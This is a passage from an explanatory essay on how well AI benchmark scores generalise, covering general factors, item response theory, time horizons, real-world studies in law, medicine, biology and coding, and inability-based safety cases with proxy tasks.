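Researchers have plenty of data on step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are causal claims, for which correlations between scores are weaker evidence. Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion is only about ranking, so the museum still wouldn't know whether the better model catches 86% of Ming fakes or 40%.

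### Correlations and the general factor

A correlation of 1 between two tests means systems' scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the scores have no linear relation. Suppose a tester gives three tests to 50 systems and puts the correlations between the tests in a table, called a *correlation matrix*.

| | Algebra | Geometry | Porcelain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
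| Geometry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Porcelain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

*Principal component analysis* puts the three tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between systems. This first component has weights of 0.60 for algebra, 0.60 for geometry and 0.54 for porcelain, and it accounts for 78% of the total variance. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, accounts for 15%. Its weights are 0.84 for porcelain and −0.38 for each mathematics test, so it is high for systems that are better at porcelain than expected from their mathematics scores. The third component is the difference between algebra and geometry, and it accounts for the remaining 7%.

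*Factor analysis* treats each score as partly due to something the tests share and partly due to something specific to that test. A test's correlation with a shared factor is called its *loading*. If the tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.89, 0.89 and 0.67 reproduce all three correlations. A *general factor* is a single shared factor that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

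Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 80% for each mathematics test but only 45% for the porcelain test. A museum that read only that "one component carries 78% of the variance" would overestimate how well general ability predicts scores on the porcelain test.

### How closely AI benchmarks agree

The research organization Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank language models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve and two models are picked at random, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on another about 80% of the time within a category and 75% of the time between categories. Step 1 of the argument is therefore well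 supported for the kinds of benchmark people commonly run.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the organization's capabilities index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. The first component explained about half the variance and gave the benchmarks similar positive weights. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more correlated than they are.

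The second component was only borderline distinguishable from chance. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and that the gains did not extend to advanced mathematics. A difference like this matters to the museum because its task depends on photographs, and two models with the same general score could differ in vision.

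Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve them all. The two worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but in the contingent world a model would get better at spotting fake porcelain only if its developer worked on something similar, which few customers ask for.

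The second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat better evidence, though training on such data might also help with other tasks. A more direct test would be to see whether models' scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual follow the general component. A set of unpublished porcelain photographs might work, but people outside the developers don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

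### Models released years apart

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so unrelated abilities can be highly correlated. For example, if a tester has two models from each of three years, scores on two unrelated abilities could both rise from year to year, even if the better model at one ability in a given year is no better at the other.

| Year | Model | Algebra | Porcelain |
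|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A | 30% | 40% |
| 2022 | B | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 | C | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | D | 60% | 50% |
| 2026 | E | 70% | 80% |
| 2026 | F | 80% | 70% |

Across all six models, the correlation between algebra and porcelain scores is 0.83. But in every year, the model that is better at algebra is worse at porcelain, so a museum that chose between E and F by their algebra scores would pick the wrong one.

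Epoch AI acknowledges that this affects its correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests.

The same problem affects a result in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. The usual figure is 40% to 60% in human test batteries, where the psychologist Charles Spearman first proposed a general factor in 1904. But unlike the people who take those tests, the models include successive versions, each designed to improve on the last. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which inflates the correlations.

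Krakauer also grouped the models by period and analyzed their scores on four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones, by which time models specialized in step-by-step reasoning had appeared. This decline fits the idea that specialization weakens the general factor, but four models are too few to establish it. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated.

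Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large collection of results from an older leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values). A statistical model that separated size from capabilities was better than existing methods based on scaling with size at predicting scores on benchmarks it had not been fitted to.

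### Individual profiles and specialized systems

A general factor summarizes differences within a group of systems, and any one system can depart from the pattern. Given the correlation of 0.6 between algebra and porcelain, systems that score one standard deviation above the mean in algebra will average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in porcelain. If scores follow a bell curve, any one of those systems still has about a 23% chance of being below average in porcelain.

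The factor also need not correspond to anything inside a system. Krakauer distinguishes the finding that scores correlate from the claim that a single capacity causes the correlation. Some psychologists accept the finding for people but reject the causal claim, because overlapping skills, or skills that help each other develop, would also make scores correlate.

Specialized systems don't follow this pattern. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Similarly, the museum's porcelain detector catches 86% of Yuan fakes but may be unable to add two numbers. Correlations among general-purpose language models therefore don't apply to the detector, and the museum can't use a general capability index to choose between a specialized system and a general-purpose one.

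### Whether economic benchmarks measure something separate

Some recent benchmarks imitate paid work, and buyers want to know whether these add anything to a general score. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", covering professional tasks, work in a computer terminal and customer service with software tools. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, so Zhu used those for the main tests. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

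When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the release-date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points fell just short of the preset threshold of 15, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so its true size is very uncertain. The trend also includes real progress, so the adjustment removes more than a statistical artefact.

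Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks measured a separate ability. If they did, their scores should correlate in a way that the general factor doesn't explain, and a second factor should appear. Zhu counted a factor as real only if it was stronger than random numbers would produce. The second factor's strength was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu extracted three factors, but no criterion supported extracting that many.

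Zhu found evidence to the contrary by predicting models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other 11 benchmarks.

| What the prediction uses | Share of variance predicted | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% | 0.43 |

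Three factors predicted the economic scores slightly better than a single average, and the interval for the improvement excluded zero. The improvement was also clear on three of the four benchmarks individually. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

Zhu explains that the two tests disagree because they have different requirements. To count as a factor, a pattern has to be stronger than anything random data would be likely to produce, which is hard to achieve with 96 configurations. A prediction only has to improve by a small, consistent amount. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than one average did, so the information lost by using one number concerns the whole set of benchmarks, not just economic work. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims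 a benchmark measures something distinct state which of the two tests it passed.

The 77% is less encouraging for the museum than it looks, because the prediction methods learned from other models' scores on the target benchmark. The result therefore applies to predicting a new model's score on a test that dozens of models have already taken. Fitting the lines between source and target accuracy also requires such scores. If nobody has run general-purpose models on Ming porcelain, the museum has no scores to fit either kind of method to. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the 11 predictors, and predicting economic scores from academic tests alone might be harder.

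### Item response theory and abilities by subject

Total scores conceal which items a system got right. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, models each answer separately. In its common two-parameter form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d))

Here θ is the system's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is the item's *discrimination*, or how strongly success depends on ability. With a = 1 and d = 0, a system of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50% chance of success, and one with θ = 1 has a 73% chance. If a is 0, every system has the same chance of success, so the item can't be used to measure ability.

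The simplest models give each system one θ for the whole test, which assumes a general ability. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a separate ability for each subject, along with a general trait. The method pulls the subject abilities towards the general trait, and the data determine how strongly. This makes estimates for subjects with few questions more precise without forcing a system's ability to be the same in every subject.

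They applied it to the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. For most subjects, models ranked almost exactly as they did on the general trait. The rank correlation was above 0.98 for many subjects in medicine, law, history and psychology, but it was 0.85 for abstract algebra, 0.70 for "global facts" and only 0.44 for college mathematics. Someone who chose a model for college mathematics by its score on the general trait would often choose badly, even though that score and the mathematics score come from the same benchmark and question format.

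When Xie and colleagues forced all subjects to share one ordering, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. These models had done well on questions that fit their own subject's ordering but not the shared one. Most models in the sample are small open models from past years, and about 98% are community variants of a few originals, so the exact correlations may not hold for current commercial models. Some of the low correlations in mathematics may also reflect guessing, since most of those questions were hard for these models.

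A high general trait can also have causes other than ability. Most of the 20 top-ranked models belonged to one series, and leaderboard users had already questioned its unusually strong results. If a model was trained on many of a benchmark's questions, it will do well in every subject, and this will show up in the statistics as general ability.

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and recorded which ones each question requires. They estimated an ability profile for each of 41 models and used it to predict whether the model would answer unseen questions correctly. The AUROC, multiplied by 100 as before, was 80 to 89 within a benchmark and 77 to 86 across benchmarks. Such profiles could help with a mix shift, because a tester can check which abilities the target items need. But all the benchmarks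 in this comparison were mathematical, and a profile can't cover an ability that none of the source items requires.

### The argument from difficulty

The museum might argue from difficulty instead of correlation. Suppose its specialist thinks Ming fakes are generally easier to spot than the Yuan fakes in the test. A system that caught 86% of the Yuan fakes should then catch at least 86% of the Ming ones. People often reason this way about AI, for example when they assume that a model that can answer doctoral-level science questions can also answer school-level ones.

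The argument requires success on both populations to depend on the same ability. In the formula, a success rate of 86% corresponds to aθ + d of about 1.8. If every item has a = 1 and Ming fakes are easier by one unit, the sum rises to 2.8 and the catch rate to 94%. But if the system's ability with Ming porcelain is also two units lower than with Yuan, the sum is 0.8 and the catch rate is 69%, even though the items are easier.

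It also needs one order of difficulty, which a single ability doesn't guarantee. The table shows two items with different discrimination.

| System's ability | Item 1 (a = 2, d = 0) | Item 2 (a = 0.5, d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 12% | 50% |
| θ = 1 | 88% | 73% |

Item 1 is harder for the weaker system and easier for the stronger one. Items have the same order of difficulty for every system only if they all discriminate equally.

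In practice, the order of difficulty usually comes from a person's judgement, which may not match what is hard for a system. The specialist might find Ming fakes easy because their brushwork is clumsy. Those same fakes would be hard for a system that responds to the cobalt if their forgers had used the right pigment.

Data from language models suggest that such mismatches are common. GPQA-Diamond's question writers labelled each question's difficulty, from hard undergraduate to expert. When NIST estimated how difficult the questions were for 22 leading models, the typical difficulty was nearly the same at every level. Difficulty varied more by subject, and chemistry was the hardest. People and models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, a tester could not have used the labels to infer that a model that passed the "expert" questions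 would pass the "hard undergraduate" ones.

Xie and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in MMLU, where the estimated discrimination was zero for about a fifth of the questions. Models answered 17% of these correctly on average, below the 25% expected from guessing, and models with a higher general trait tended to do slightly worse. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys or attractive wrong options. Answering them correctly would not show that a model can answer the other MMLU questions.

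A tester can make the argument safer by estimating difficulty from the results of similar systems instead of asking people. For Ming porcelain, though, this would require proven Ming fakes. The argument is also more plausible when the easier task is a step within the harder one. For example, a model that writes out a correct solution to a pair of equations must have done the arithmetic in it.

### Time horizons in different domains

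METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, measures difficulty by how long a task takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a version of the item response formula, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes people, and β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averaged about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 86% of 15-minute ones.

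This argument from difficulty worked reasonably well within software but would have failed badly across domains. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, science questions and contest mathematics. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its visual interface. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have had a horizon of between one and three minutes on those tasks.

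One possible reason is that the two domains are hard in different ways. The OSWorld paper, which introduced a test of computer use, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking takes people almost no time, so it adds little to a task's measured difficulty, but it often stopped the models. Horizons also grew at different rates, doubling every two to six months in the software and reasoning domains and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. Many of these estimates are rough because METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks and had to assume a value for β.

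In other domains, length hardly measures difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop given the difference in length. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Even in software, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length determined difficulty, it would have succeeded about half the time on each task.

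The horizons therefore depend on which tasks the tester includes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also found that doubling times were more stable than horizons when allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

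Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

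The same evaluation included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these gaps may not last. But no one could have predicted the gaps from the 27-hour figure alone, because it comes from tasks whose answers a tester can check.

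## From test items to real work and dangerous capabilities

So far, the main difference between the museum's test and its planned use has been the pieces of porcelain involved. In everyday use, a curator also reads each verdict and decides whether to pay for a laboratory test, and the museum cares how many fakes this whole process finds. If the detector flags 86% of fakes and curators follow up on 70% of those flags, the museum finds only about 60% of its fakes. The museum could not have learned the 70% follow-up rate by testing the detector alone.

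The same happens when a language model goes from answering test questions to being used in an office or a clinic. The system now includes tools, such as a search engine, and users, who choose what to ask and what to do with the answer. Success means a memo without errors or a patient who recovers, rather than a correct answer.

### Supported results that do not join

These changes show up in the five facts that Reynolds recommends writing down. The table lists those facts for a legal benchmark and for a law firm that uses the benchmarked model.

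| Field | Legal benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a model | The model, a search index, prompts and lawyers who review the drafts |
| Population | New questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | A set prompt, set tools and a scoring method | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Right or wrong answer | Serious defect left in the final memo |
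| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

Like "Chinese porcelain", the label "legal tasks" would fit both columns and hide the difference between them.

A firm might try to close the gap with a second study. Reynolds gives a hypothetical example in which both studies are sound. In the first, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with all the necessary text. In the second, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for cases itself. The firm wrongly concludes that its reviewed memos will be almost free of serious errors.

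But suppose the application overlooks a controlling case, one that settles the question, on 20% of requests, so that 200 of 1,000 memos lack a case they need. The citations they do contain are genuine, and the review procedure doesn't require lawyers to search for missing ones, so the firm sends out all 200 with a serious defect. This is compatible with both results, because the first study never required a search and the second counted only invented citations. The firm could also count omissions by making its own list of controlling cases for a sample of requests.

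Something similar has happened with real products. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented statements) because the tools searched trusted databases. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) then found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries. The products may have improved since, but the vendors' argument would still be weak, because a tool can misreport what a reliable database contains.

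Two results can't always be combined, even when all five fields match. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90% of defects in the same systems' drafts. Reynolds points out that higher-scoring systems might err mostly by omitting cases, which lawyers rarely notice, while lower-scoring ones might err mostly by inventing citations, which lawyers easily spot. The table gives hypothetical figures for 1,000 drafts from each of two systems.

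| System | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Defects left | Defects predicted from the 90% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 50 | 9 (18%) | 41 | 5 |
| Low benchmark score | 450 | 441 (98%) | 9 | 45 |

Lawyers catch 450 of the 500 defects, so the 90% is correct. Yet the system with the better score and the better drafts ends up with more defective memos. In Reynolds's notation, B is the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo:

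P(Z ∣ B) = Σ P(Z ∣ D = d, B) × P(D = d ∣ B)

The review study provides only P(Z ∣ D), an average over all the systems. The firm can use that average if, once the state of the draft is known, the benchmark score doesn't help predict the outcome of review. To check this, the firm needs separate review results for each system.

### Medical questions and the people who ask them

A medical exam question includes the facts a doctor needs, but a patient may not know which symptoms to mention. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how much this matters in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the British public ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

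When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases on average, and participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%. Participants often left out relevant details and did not always accept a correct suggestion.

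Missing details can make a model's answers less accurate even without a misunderstanding. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete, open-ended prompts like those people write when they try to diagnose themselves. Expert and non-expert judges agreed that the answer was correct in only 31% of 94 cases.

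Conversation itself also seems to lower scores. *AutoMedic* (2025) compared models' accuracy on six sets of medical questions with their accuracy when the same material came up in conversation, and every model did worse in conversation. Models that did well on the questions generally stayed relatively strong, so the ranking carried over better than the accuracy did, but two models' accuracy fell much further than the others'.

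The problem also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU into 7,336 conversations between users and two models. A model's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of users working with it, and the two accuracies differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The team also built a program to imitate users. Training it on part of the data raised the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points, so simulated users may eventually make such tests cheaper.

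Medical training doesn't guarantee that users will benefit from a language model's knowledge. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

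But some users benefit a great deal. In a trial with 68 medical students, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students had more to gain than the physicians, who already scored 74% unaided, though the two trials used different cases and scoring. A hospital therefore can't predict how much its staff would gain by looking only at the model's score. It also needs to know how well its staff diagnose without the model and whether they would accept the model's advice when it is right.

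All of these studies used written cases. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without an AI system that commented on their notes. The results depend heavily on the outcome examined.

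| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's advice | Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 reviewed outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate |
| Use of the advice | Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3% |
| Quality of the notes | Officers with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

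After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were rarer than expected, so the trial could not detect a small benefit, though it does make a large one unlikely. Most patients recover from common illnesses whatever is in the notes, so even a real improvement in diagnosis may have little effect on treatment failure.

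### Biology questions and laboratory work

Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. They first looked for signs of this in written tests. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models.

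Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

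So few people finished that the main result is imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. When the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

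Novices gained much more when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some allowing up to 13 hours of work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results.

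The two studies used different people and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of physical work. The laboratory tasks required steady hands, sterile technique and the right materials, which written problems don't test. But in both studies, some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. In the computer study, models working alone often outperformed the novices they were helping. In the laboratory, participants struggled to get accurate help with one core task, and the models often recommended the wrong materials.

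Scores can fall when test items become more like research, even if the test involves no laboratory work. *LABBench2* (2026) changed the items of an older biology benchmark in this way, for example by replacing multiple choice with free answers and by requiring models to find sources or work with files. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model.

The laboratory trial may also understate what AI could do for a determined user. METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that 40% never uploaded an image, which might have helped them diagnose problems. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year to check how informative the faster written tests are. This trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major biology benchmark.

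### Coding tests and the judgement of maintainers

In software, researchers can compare a test score with a professional's verdict on the same work. In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real problems from public software projects, and automated tests check their fixes. In practice, a maintainer also reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the project.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

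Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points below the automated ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the problem at all.

Both sides of this comparison used the same tasks and the same AI work, so the gap comes from the outcome being measured, and a more representative sample of tasks would not have removed it. But METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current models.

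OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that automated tests can also reject solutions that work, because a project's tests often check for one specific change. METR had maintainers review a small number of changes that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 problems. In that sample, this error was much too small to offset the changes the tests wrongly accepted.

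A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know how its failures are distributed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts. If it always fails on the same 30% of tasks, the company can give those tasks to people, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check everything. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily across 14 leading models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but that a combined measure of consistency, robustness and the models' ability to predict their own failures barely improved. It suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for a system that works alone.

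### Two samples of paid work

Some benchmarks are meant to sample paid work directly. Two examples are OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) and the *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025. Both measure how often an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but their results at launch were very different.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
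| Origin of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations based them on their own work | Freelancers supplied projects that clients had paid for |
| Typical products | Reports, spreadsheets and presentations | 3D models, building designs, videos, audio and web applications |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

"Paid work" is another topic label, and the two benchmarks sample very different parts of it. In late 2025, someone might have concluded from the first result alone that AI could match professionals on nearly half of their work, or from the second alone that it could do almost none.

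The freelance score has risen quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% about eight months after the launch. The next-best model had 8.3% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the textbook confidence interval for 41.3% runs from about 35% to 48%, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

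The 41.3% is a share of projects and may not match the share of hours or income. Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project. But according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects together represent over 6,000 hours and more than $140,000 of work, an average of more than 25 hours and about $600 each. A few large projects therefore account for much of the total. If AI does better on the small ones, it could complete 41% of the projects but a much smaller share of the paid work.

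Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. An architect, for example, also has to find out what a client wants and respond when the client's plans change. No benchmark made of finished briefs tests that part of the job, so reweighting the tasks can't account for it.

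For buyers who only want to rank models, a benchmark of paid work may add little to what academic tests show. On the leaderboard that Zhu analysed, GDPval and the three other economic benchmarks correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. The leaderboard also reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which compares models with each other but doesn't measure the share of tasks a model does well.

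### Proxy tasks and claims of inability

Some tasks, such as attacking a hospital's computers, are too dangerous to test directly. Developers instead use *proxy tasks*, which are safe to run and should reveal whether a model has the dangerous ability. For computer attacks, these are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

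Developers have used such tests mainly to argue that a model is not dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that the first structured safety arguments for advanced models would be of this kind, called *inability arguments*, and that developers would need other arguments as models became more capable.

A claim of inability needs a different kind of proxy from a claim of ability.

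| Claim | Required link between proxy and real task | Suitable proxy |
|---|---|---|
| "It can" | Any system that passes the proxy could also do the real task | At least as hard as the real task, with every step included |
| "It cannot" | Any system that could do the real task would also pass the proxy | No harder than the real task, and limited to steps that the task can't do without |

Suppose the proxy task is to find a simple planted flaw in a small program. If every attack on a hospital required finding a subtler flaw in a larger program, a model that failed the proxy at full effort would be unlikely to manage the attack. A model that passed might still fail at the attack, so the proxy can only support the claim that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A very difficult puzzle would give poor support for that claim, because a model might fail it and still be able to exploit the ordinary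 mistakes that real attackers look for.

The step also has to be unavoidable. If an attacker could get in with a stolen password, the model's failure to find software flaws would not show that the hospital was safe from it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works out an inability argument for cyberattacks, therefore starts from specific ways that a model could cause harm. Its proxy tasks are adequate only if failing them implies that the harm is of no concern. The template also warns that combined scores may not reflect the full range of real-world ability, because skills interact. For instance, a model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time would complete all ten in only about 35% of attempts, if its failures are independent and it can't retry a step.

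An inability claim reverses the argument from difficulty by inferring failure on a harder task from failure on an easier one, so it also relies on people and models finding the same things hard. But a model that can't click accurately through a practice website might still write working attack code.

When models did worse than experts on written biology questions, METR explains, companies could use those results to help rule out danger, since someone who can't answer questions about a procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. Models now outperform experts on most such benchmarks, so the results no longer support the claim that a model can't guide a beginner. But they don't establish that it can, because few participants in the laboratory trial completed the work, even though they had models that did very well on such questions.

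### Full effort

A failed test supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if the model would have failed however hard the tester tried to make it succeed. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes this condition in the standard form of the argument. The model must fail the proxy tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which is further training aimed at those tasks. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it after release.

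The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails all of 50 independent attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 50 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. A tester's 50 failed attempts therefore don't rule out success by an attacker who can make thousands.

By this standard, neither METR's coding study nor the laboratory trial could support a general claim that the models can't do these tasks. The coding agents had only one attempt, and many of the novices used only part of what the models offered. The trial is good evidence about similar novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't show what an expert team could have achieved with the same models.

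### Official requirements

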